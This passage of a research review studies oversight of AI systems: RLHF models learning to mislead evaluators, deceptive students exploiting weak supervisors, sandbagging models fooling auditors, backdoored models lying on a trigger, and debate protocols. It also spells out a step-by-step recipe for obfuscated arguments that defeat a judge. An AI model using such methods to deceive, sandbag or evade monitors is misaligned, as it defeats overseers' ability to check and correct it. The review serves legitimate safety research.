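Yang and colleagues made this comparison for a series of students supervised by GPT-2-XL. Stronger students knew more, so the region's share of all cases grew, but the deception score grew faster, especially when the rival goal directly rewarded harmful choices. Yang and colleagues concluded that the larger region explains only a limited part of the increase in the score, and that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive.

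This is evidence that errors shift toward what the supervisor cannot check as the gap in ability widens. It is weaker evidence about how concentrated any one student's errors are in that region, since a score can grow faster than the region and still be below the region's share. A fairer baseline would also include only cases the student got right without the rival goal, because only those can become new errors.

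### Whether the student must know what its supervisor knows

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student can tell where its supervisor's knowledge ends and gives up accuracy beyond that point. But the same pattern could arise without the student representing its supervisor. In the first experiments, the student was trained on the supervisor's probabilities. A probability of 0.95 for the correct answer pushes the student strongly toward that answer, 0.55 has little effect, and 0.3 pushes it toward the wrong answer. A competing goal that pushed equally hard on every case would therefore change the student's answers mainly where the labels were weak or wrong.

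One of their examples fits this simpler explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the model must choose between a list of methods and a harmless reply that suggests legal help. After training on human labels, the student, Mistral-7B, gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.99, while the supervisor, GPT-2, gave it 0.43. Training Mistral on GPT-2's labels alone produced a probability of 0.53, and adding the helpfulness goal lowered this to 0.30. Poor supervision had already brought the probability close to 0.5, so even a small further drop would have made the student favor the list of methods.

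Yang and colleagues tried training the student only on correct labels to which the supervisor had assigned a probability of at least 0.75. This did not reduce the deception score, which they take as a sign that some mechanism deeper than bad labels is involved. However, removing the other labels also left the student with no guidance on the cases its supervisor found hard. The student's training for helpfulness may have determined its behavior in those cases because no labels counteracted it.

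Deception scores were consistently somewhat lower when the weak model supervised a medium-sized model, which then supervised Mistral-7B, than when the weak model supervised Mistral-7B directly. Both explanations predict this, because an intermediate model that knows more cases leaves fewer for a deceptive student to exploit and also supplies better labels.

Which explanation is right matters if the supervisor changes, though it may not matter to a reviewer who only wants to know where the errors are. A student that tracks its supervisor's knowledge could adapt to a new supervisor, whereas a student shaped by poor labels would need more training to do so. Training can produce selective behavior without a plan, as it did in Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which learned to treat susceptible users differently.

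These experiments are now mostly out of date as evidence of what models can do. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even the largest student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, is far less capable than the models of 2026. Tests of o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more capable of the behavior that Yang and colleagues suspected.

### Answers that look right

People can also become worse at evaluating a model as it is trained for their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

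Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues rewarded answers using a model that predicted human ratings. They tried two versions of the model, one based on ratings of similar answers and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to build such a model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

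| Task and basis of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The evaluators' false positive rate, or how often they approved a wrong output, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' answers and programs became barely more accurate.

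Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a different mix of questions. Unlike in the earlier filtering example, training removed few errors here but made the remaining ones harder to notice.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that seemed to come from the passage, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The evaluators made no less effort with the trained model, spending an average of 558 seconds on its programs compared with 540 on the original model's.

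Evaluators were also more often confident when they were wrong after training. On reading questions, training increased the number of wrong answers that evaluators approved with 100% confidence. On programming tasks, it mainly increased approvals of incorrect programs at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers expect to overlook bugs. Wen and colleagues caution that these ratings are not true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%. Even so, a team that reviewed only doubtful judgments would have missed the wrong answers that evaluators confidently approved.

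The gap between the reward and the truth seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs directly, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. Their detector did little better than guessing on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. A detector that catches planted deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

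Both models had about 7 billion parameters, so their error rates are no guide to those of current systems. The evaluators were also in a hurry, and none of the wrong answers hurt anyone. Still, the result shows that training for approval can hide errors from evaluators trying hard to find them.

### One adviser or two

Debate is a scalable oversight method meant to give the evaluator, or judge, the missing information. Two advisers who know more than the judge argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

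In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Their advisers had read the stories and could show them short quotations verified by software. Some advisers were people, mostly from a university debating team, and others were copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with AI advisers and both human and AI judges.

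| Study | Judges | Advisers | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Human | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Human | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

The averages for consultancy combine honest and dishonest advice. Judges were right in only 60% of sessions where a human adviser argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving them. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one, because catching it in a clumsy lie told them which side it was on.

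That protection depends on the adviser being unskilled. Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the one a judge was most likely to believe. In consultancy, this helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and AI judges became less accurate. In debate, it helped the correct side more, and the judges became more accurate.

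A dishonest adviser can mislead a judge by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the wrong judgments that Michael and colleagues examined in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the adviser. An opponent in a debate can supply that evidence, so the judge doesn't have to know what to ask for.

Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments with confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Since the judges were right on 88% overall, about two thirds of their errors must have been among the 35% of judgments they were less sure of. Reviewing those judgments would have been a fairly good way to find errors in this case.

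It would have worked less well on the judgments that Michael and colleagues collected. In human consultancies, judges were overconfident at most confidence levels. In human debates, they tended to be underconfident below 90% confidence and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were wrong 12% of the time.

In both studies, advisers could prove that a quotation came from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The models had received training that encouraged honesty, so debate might work differently with models that were trying to deceive.

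Later work extends debate to questions on which people already hold opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims, using human judges and four kinds of AI judge. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate, but even the best, AI judges given human personas, were right only 78.5% of the time.

A debate may do harm even when its verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can win honestly and also convey something unrelated to the question through which acceptable statements it chooses.

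### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can refute a false argument only by finding the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters could often prevent this by using an *obfuscated argument*. Such an argument has so many steps that neither debater can tell which one is wrong, even though both know that the conclusion is false.

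A dishonest debater can build such an argument as follows:

1. Choose a claim that would support the false answer and that an honest debater might plausibly make.
2. Make sure that the claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, with further claims of the same kind.

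After enough repetitions, some of the claims will almost certainly be false. The debater does not know which ones, so it cannot reveal them under questioning.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Efficient tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But being able to tell which, for any *X* the opponent might choose, would amount to factoring the number, which is extremely hard.

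Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably learn to distrust that particular argument. They were more worried by physics problems, where obfuscated arguments looked much like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, and a single mistake could ruin it. A dishonest opponent can then say that it must contain a flaw somewhere, just as an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument.

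Suppose a judge faces a 1,000-step argument that is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass this check 98% of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

The view that the hardest cases are the most dangerous fits obfuscated arguments better than it fits Wen and colleagues' results. Here the judge knows that the case is hard, and a team that reviewed doubtful cases would select it. But the judge is as unsure about the sound argument as about the false one, so the team could use the judge's doubt to find cases that need more work, though not to tell which of them are bad.

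### Making the prover point to the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in its opponent's argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches a question simple enough for a human to judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong.

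Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, nine true and one false, and neither debater knows which is false. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified debate, the prover picks a part and a human immediately judges whether it is true. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing by challenging the estimate. The estimator can therefore say that the whole claim is false, because one part must be wrong.

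A dishonest estimator could cast the same doubt on a true claim. An honest prover who knows that all ten parts are true can then challenge any of them and gain 0.1 for certain. This gain is small compared with what the prover lost when the estimator rejected the whole claim, so the protocol increases the rewards each round.

How much larger depends on how sensitive the argument is to small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of changing when each part has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a *ρ* of 10, because if exactly one part, chosen at random, is always wrong, each part is wrong only 10% of the time but the argument always fails. They contrast this with a majority verdict. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive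 studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is only 4.

If the prover can find a sufficiently stable argument for the truth and knows the answer to each part, it can win by being honest. If the argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, even when its conclusion is true. A developer using the protocol to decide whether an AI is safe to deploy would sometimes reject a safe one, which is usually less dangerous than deploying an unsafe one. But if every argument for safety were unstable, the developer might learn little from the protocol.

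The protection against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions. A dishonest prover could still win on a few, and the theorem does not guarantee that those few are harmless. This is a weakness for one-off decisions, such as whether to deploy a powerful AI, which is the decision that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The theorem's limit on this computation grows with 2³^*q*^, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few parts.

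An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected result is a reason to try the protocol with real models, but it cannot establish how often the models' arguments will be stable.

### When the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games against one another and rated them with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time.

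The researchers measured each model's general ability with a separate Elo score, based on people's votes between chatbots. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used that relationship to predict the results of overseeing a system 400 points stronger. Their predictions allow for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Every link must succeed for the chain to work, so a chain of two links that each succeed 70% of the time works only 49% of the time.

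| Game | What the overseer must do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, success generally falls further as the gap grows.

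These predictions assume that the trends among the tested models continue. The prediction for hidden flaws looks pessimistic compared with the game results, in which even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The attackers were also following instructions to deceive, and an AI that can act out an escape in a story may not be able to escape in reality.

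Stronger attackers won more often when the task was to hide a flaw in a program, because they more often wrote a flaw that worked. A flaw worked if the program passed its ordinary tests but failed on an input the attacker chose. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working flaw written by a stronger model than one written by a weaker model.

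## Whether disagreement and doubt mark harmful outputs

Even without an answer key, a team can see when its evaluators disagree or report low confidence. These signals help the team find harmful outputs only if they occur more often for harmful outputs than for harmless ones. The evidence in this section is about individual outputs, because auditors who suspect a whole model are making a different kind of judgment.

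### When automated evaluators disagree

Security teams test language models with vulnerability scanners, programs that send a model many hostile prompts and use an automated evaluator to decide whether each attack succeeded. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results depend on the evaluator. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack from the open-source scanner Garak against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then judged the same responses with two evaluators. Garak's default evaluator mostly looks for keywords and other fixed patterns, while the second, the language model Grok-4.1, worked from a general description of a successful attack.

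The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%.

To estimate which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, verify the responses in those 22 categories. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of a sample of 200.

| Attack category | Garak's default matched the verifier | Grok-4.1 matched the verifier |
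|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
| All 22 categories | 72% | 89% |

The Misleading responses were not hard to judge. Garak's rule was wrong so consistently that reversing all its verdicts would have made it 98% accurate. Malware is more serious, but the disagreement there also came mostly from a bad rule. A team that treated disagreement as a sign of danger would have flagged most of the responses in both categories, whether or not the attacks had worked.

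In the controversial topics category, neither evaluator matched the verifier much more often than a coin flip would, and the verifier itself missed three responses in the sample that the human annotator counted as successful attacks. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both evaluators do badly, the standard for success may be ambiguous. People can disagree about whether a model has "engaged" with a controversial topic even if its reply would do no serious harm.

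### Disagreement among human raters

People also disagree about safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group of 104 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert's label differed from the majority's in 34% of the conversations. In nearly nine tenths of those, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

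Some disagreements depend on who is rating. In one conversation from the dataset, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of White raters. A small panel could therefore be unanimous because of who was on it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a similar effect for AI-generated images, where the youngest adults caught more biased content than older raters.

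Raters can also agree about how bad something is but use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) that some people use only the ends of a scale while others cluster their scores around a few values. If one rater gives a response 2 out of 4 and another gives it 4, they may still agree about how harmful it is.

### Whether severe cases divide raters most

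Most recent studies find more disagreement about mild or borderline content than about severe content. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of eight models' responses to hostile prompts, on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not at all harmful, and almost never put the same response at opposite ends of the scale.

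However, this could be because so many responses were at the harmless end. If raters disagree about 10% of 9,000 mild responses and 30% of 1,000 severe ones, they will disagree about 900 mild responses and only 300 severe ones, even though they are three times as likely to disagree about a severe response. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a 2025 paper that covers four of the same models, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. One of the four, Pixtral 12B, was especially easy to provoke into harmful responses, and raters disagreed more than 20% of the time about its responses at the severe end of the scale.

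In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) studied only difficult prompts, those that a group of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six students rated them on a scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The students agreed most at the two ends of the scale, and when they disagreed they usually chose neighboring categories. The prompts were requests to a model rather than its outputs, but the ratings suggest that people find some cases clear even when classifiers are uncertain.

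Part of this pattern is built into rating scales. A response can average "completely harmful", the top of the scale, only if every rater chose that category. To test whether severe harms divide people less, researchers need a measure of severity that does not come from the same ratings.

One approach is to compare types of harm. Many studies do this with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

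κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, measured agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators using kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.68 for harmless prompts and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous ones. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that most AI judges agreed with people best on material about child sexual abuse, but less than average on self-harm, which can also be very serious. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine how much evaluators agree.

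Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If two judges agree on 95% of responses and each calls half of them harmful, kappa is 0.90. If each calls only 5% harmful, the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.47, because two judges who rarely find harm would agree on 90.5% by chance. A low kappa for a rare type of harm may therefore reflect its rarity.

### Disputed responses can still be more harmful

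Raters disagree less about severe cases, but disputed outputs could still be more harmful than average. A typical output is plainly harmless, so a disputed one may be worse than typical without being among the worst. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models treat disability, provides some evidence. Two raters labeled each response as harmful or safe, and a fifth member of the rating team decided the cases on which they disagreed.

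| | Raters agreed | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 382 | 143 |
| Harmful responses | 67 | 57 |
| Rate of harm | 17.5% | 40% |
| Share of all harmful responses | 54% | 46% |

Responses that raters disagreed about were more than twice as likely to be harmful as the others. But raters agreed least about subtler harms, such as pitying or ignoring disabled people, and most about physical harm and stereotyping.

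Both raters called the 67 responses in the first column harmful, so neither missed them. The dangerous cases would be harmful responses that both raters called safe, but the study can't show how many there were because the extra rater judged only the disputed responses.

Raters sometimes disagree because one side has made a mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human raters disagreed with most AI raters, although both groups had the same written definitions. The human raters had often misapplied them, for example by flagging death threats with no identifiable target, which the definitions did not count. In those cases the disagreement marked content that only looked harmful.

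*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of responses that AI annotators disagreed about. Some were mildly unethical advice or safe answers to unsafe requests, but others sounded like refusals while giving the user what they had asked for. An evaluator fooled by the polite opening would approve such a response, and a second evaluator who read further could catch the error.

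### What a deceptive model reports about its answer

Disagreement comes from evaluators, but the model that wrote an answer can also report doubt about it. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models for two separate ratings of each answer. *Belief* is how likely the model reports the answer to be factually correct. *Commitment* is how firmly the model reports that it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Both run from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtract one from the other:

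gap = commitment − belief.

A con artist who knows a story is false but is ready to defend it would have low belief, high commitment and a large positive gap. A model's belief and commitment scores are only what it reports, and they may not match what happens inside the network.

Asad and colleagues used five prompts. Two asked for a correct answer, delivered either plainly or persuasively. Three asked for a false one, which the model had to state plainly, make appear honest, or deliver with the highest confidence it could justify. The models answered questions from three benchmarks:

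- ThoughtCrime, from which the researchers took 100 choices between two options in ethically difficult situations.
- DeceptionBench, with 300 scenarios that put the model under pressure to mislead, for example in business or healthcare.
- MASK, from which they took 334 items about known facts and disinformation.

A separate AI monitor read each answer and the reasoning behind it, and judged whether the model was trying to mislead someone. On ThoughtCrime, the three main models almost never deceived unless told to. On the other two benchmarks, they sometimes deceived even when the prompt asked for a correct answer. Asad and colleagues call this emergent deception. The table shows the average ratings for two of the models when the prompt plainly asked for a correct answer.

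| Model and benchmark | Belief, deceptive answers | Belief, other answers | Commitment, deceptive answers | Commitment, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In every row, belief was much lower for deceptive answers, while commitment fell less. When Asad and colleagues showed Qwen its deceptive MASK answers in a new conversation, its average belief in them was 0.16, compared with 0.77 for its other answers, so the low belief was not just an effect of the original conversation.

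Prompting for more confidence also did little to raise belief. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers averaged 0.44 when it was prompted to make a falsehood appear honest and 0.85 when it was prompted for maximum confidence, but its belief stayed below 0.1 in both cases.

### How well low belief detects deception

Asad and colleagues report that low belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when they included instructed deception. This figure pools answers to all five prompts, so it partly reflects the difference between prompts that asked for a falsehood and prompts that did not. For emergent deception, which no prompt asked for, the AUROC was at most 0.89, and it was only 0.72 for GLM on DeceptionBench.

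A detector with an AUROC of 0.89 might catch 80% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. If 100 answers in 10,000 were deceptive, it would flag 2,060 answers, of which only 80, or about one in 26, would be deceptive. Because the flagged answers would still include most of the deceptive ones, this resembles pattern A from the start of the report, in which the unsure cases contain most of the harm, except that here the doubt is the model's own.

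A model's reported belief in its answer may help identify deception partly because the monitor excludes honest mistakes and looks for evidence that the model was deliberately misleading someone. A model whose reasoning shows that it knows an answer is false will tend to report low belief in it. The result doesn't show that low belief would reveal errors the model hasn't noticed.

Belief also wasn't informative for the third model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model seldom deceived without instructions to do so, but in the 27 deceptive DeceptionBench answers that came with a rating, its average belief was 0.78, slightly higher than for its other answers.

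The clearest failures came from models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. With this trigger, the average belief in the false answers was 0.84 for a version of Gemma and 0.87 for a version of Qwen. For the Qwen version, neither belief nor commitment did much better than guessing. Asad and colleagues think these models behave as though they believe the false answers they were trained to give. If so, asking a model what it believes can expose its lies but not the false answers it believes, which could do just as much harm.

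### The reader's doubt and the model's

Readers see how an answer is written, but they don't see the model's belief unless someone asks for it. Asad and colleagues showed student volunteers pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking. Without knowing the models' ratings, the volunteers picked the answer with the higher commitment in 37 of 47 choices (78.7%).

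With only 47 choices, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%. That count excludes four cases in which the volunteer found both answers equally convincing. Something other than commitment may also have persuaded the volunteers. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version with extra training, and the two models might have written differently in other ways.

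In a separate task, volunteers rated how confident answers sounded on a scale equivalent to 1 to 10. The answers they considered deceptive sounded almost as confident as those they considered honest, averaging 7.4 and 7.9 respectively.

People may therefore have the least doubt about the deceptive answers they are most inclined to follow, even when the model rates those answers as probably false. An evaluator who relies on their own doubt could pass a deceptive answer that they would have caught by asking the model one more question.

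Training can widen this difference. Asad and colleagues trained the extra version of Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers, none of which included confidence ratings. They compared the two versions on prompts where both had deceived. On DeceptionBench, the share of deceptive answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%, while average belief hardly changed.

If developers responded to low reported belief with closer review or a lower reward, training could teach a model to report high belief in everything, which might make the reports less useful. Asad and colleagues did not train a model under those conditions. Their benchmarks also do not measure how serious a lie's consequences are, so low belief could accompany a trivial lie as easily as a dangerous one.

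### When evaluators share blind spots

Agreement between evaluators can be an even less reliable sign of safety than disagreement is of harm, because it hides the errors they share. Suppose two judges each decide whether outputs are harmful, and each is right 90% of the time.

| How many of each judge's errors the other shares | Both wrong | Chance of error when they agree | Share of one judge's errors that disagreement reveals |
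|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as when errors are independent | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Half | 5% | 5.6% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, the second judge adds nothing, even though the judges' constant agreement might look like strong evidence that both are right.

Erez and colleagues provide a rough test of whether AI judges err independently. They had GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1, which come from three different companies, vote on the responses in the 22 categories. The three matched the verifier 85%, 82% and 89% of the time. Their majority vote matched it 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone and below the roughly 94% expected if their errors had been independent.

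The same calculation within each category of attack shows that the vote fell short of what independent judges would have achieved in 21 of the 22 categories and was perfect in the other. The shortfall therefore isn't just because some kinds of attack are harder to judge than others. It was especially large in a category called Glitch, where independent judges would have reached 89% but the vote reached only 76%.

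Mistakes by the verifier could explain a large part of the shortfall, since the human annotator disagreed with the verifier on 7% of the sample. When the verifier is wrong and all three judges are right, the calculation counts this as a shared error by the judges.

AI judges disagree, sometimes a lot. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges and found kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. Each judge was more sensitive to certain types of harm. Asad and colleagues had four models apply the same definition of deception to 600 answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 90%, while GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed on 70%. The answers had no known correct labels, so Asad and colleagues caution that agreement does not show accuracy. The pair that agreed more often might be more accurate or might share more mistakes.

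AI judges tend to disagree about the same cases that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders sorting texts into categories. In the studies where the coders were more reliable, the models' average agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. Adding AI judges may therefore mostly draw attention to cases that people already find ambiguous, and do less to reveal harmful outputs that look clearly safe to both people and models.

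## Whether auditors suspect the right models

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a judgment about the model as a whole. Auditors form that judgment by combining evidence from many outputs and tests. Auditing games can show whether auditors suspect the right models, because the researchers know which models they gave a flaw.

### The sandbagging game

In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the builders made five models. Cedar and Oak performed below their ability unless given a password, while Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. The builders also chose the tests: reasoning puzzles, programming problems, hacking exercises, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe. The rules let the auditors compare each model with a small model they knew to be benign, but not with the other four.

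In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In phase two, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. In each phase, they had to state the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign model, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

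| Model | Truth | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors correctly classified one of the five models in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one they reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, and they were 75% sure of that, but they were 92% sure that it was also sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, which it wasn't.

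Flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the phase one result doesn't show that the auditors did worse than guessing. But after an average of 32 hours on each model, they still suspected the benign models more than the sandbagging ones. In phase one, their average credence that a model was sandbagging was 93% for the benign models and 59% for the sandbagging ones.

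These credences are a poor guide to how sure the auditors felt. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated them, because the rules rewarded only figures above 90% or below 50%. The two credences of 49% in phase two are just under the limit for a benign model. The ranking of the models should be less affected. Cedar ranked last in phase one.

A team that gave extra review to every model the auditors thought more likely than not to be sandbagging would have reviewed four of the five models and skipped Cedar. Four models picked at random would have included Cedar 80% of the time. Reviewing the models the auditors were least sure about would not clearly have helped either. In phase one, no credence was close to 50%. In phase two, two were, one for a sandbagging model and one for a benign model.

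### Innocent models that look odd

In the same project, auditors had done much better in a trial game with five other models. With only 40 person-hours, they put the probability of sandbagging at 91% and 49% for the two sandbagging models and at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three benign ones. The 49% was too low for them to win, but they ranked both sandbagging models above all the benign ones.

For the final game, the builders made the sandbagging models harder to tell from weak ones. They also gave two of the benign models odd but harmless habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

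Yew was a copy of the small model that the auditors were using for comparison, the only model they knew to be benign. The builders had added layers that do nothing, so that it looked like a larger model. The auditors expected the models under audit to be more capable than the small one, so they found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, and they gave it their highest credence in phase one.

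An AI agent that helped read the transcripts made similar mistakes. It suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9% on the science questions, had aimed for a score that would look neither weak nor strong. But Baobab did better on these questions than the model it was made from.

Strange behavior is evidence of sandbagging only if sandbagging models show it more often than benign ones do. Suppose an auditor starts with a 40% credence that each model is sandbagging, and expects strange errors in 80% of sandbagging models but only 10% of benign ones. The credence then rises to 84% for a model with strange errors and falls to 13% for a model without them. If benign models are in fact just as likely to make strange errors, both credences should have stayed at 40%. If the builders have trained the strange errors out of the sandbagging models, as they did with Cedar, the auditor will suspect benign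 models that make strange errors more than the models that are sandbagging.

The auditors based most of their phase one predictions on whether new prompts raised a model's score, reasoning that the prompts might bring out a hidden ability. But benign models also improved, sometimes in response to random, unrelated text, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

The auditors did have better evidence about Cedar. They had trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors were unsure what the probes were measuring, so they gave the scores little weight.

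### Training on one correct answer

In phase two, the auditors trained the suspected model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem. They expected one example to teach a weak model little but to bring out an ability that a sandbagging model already had.

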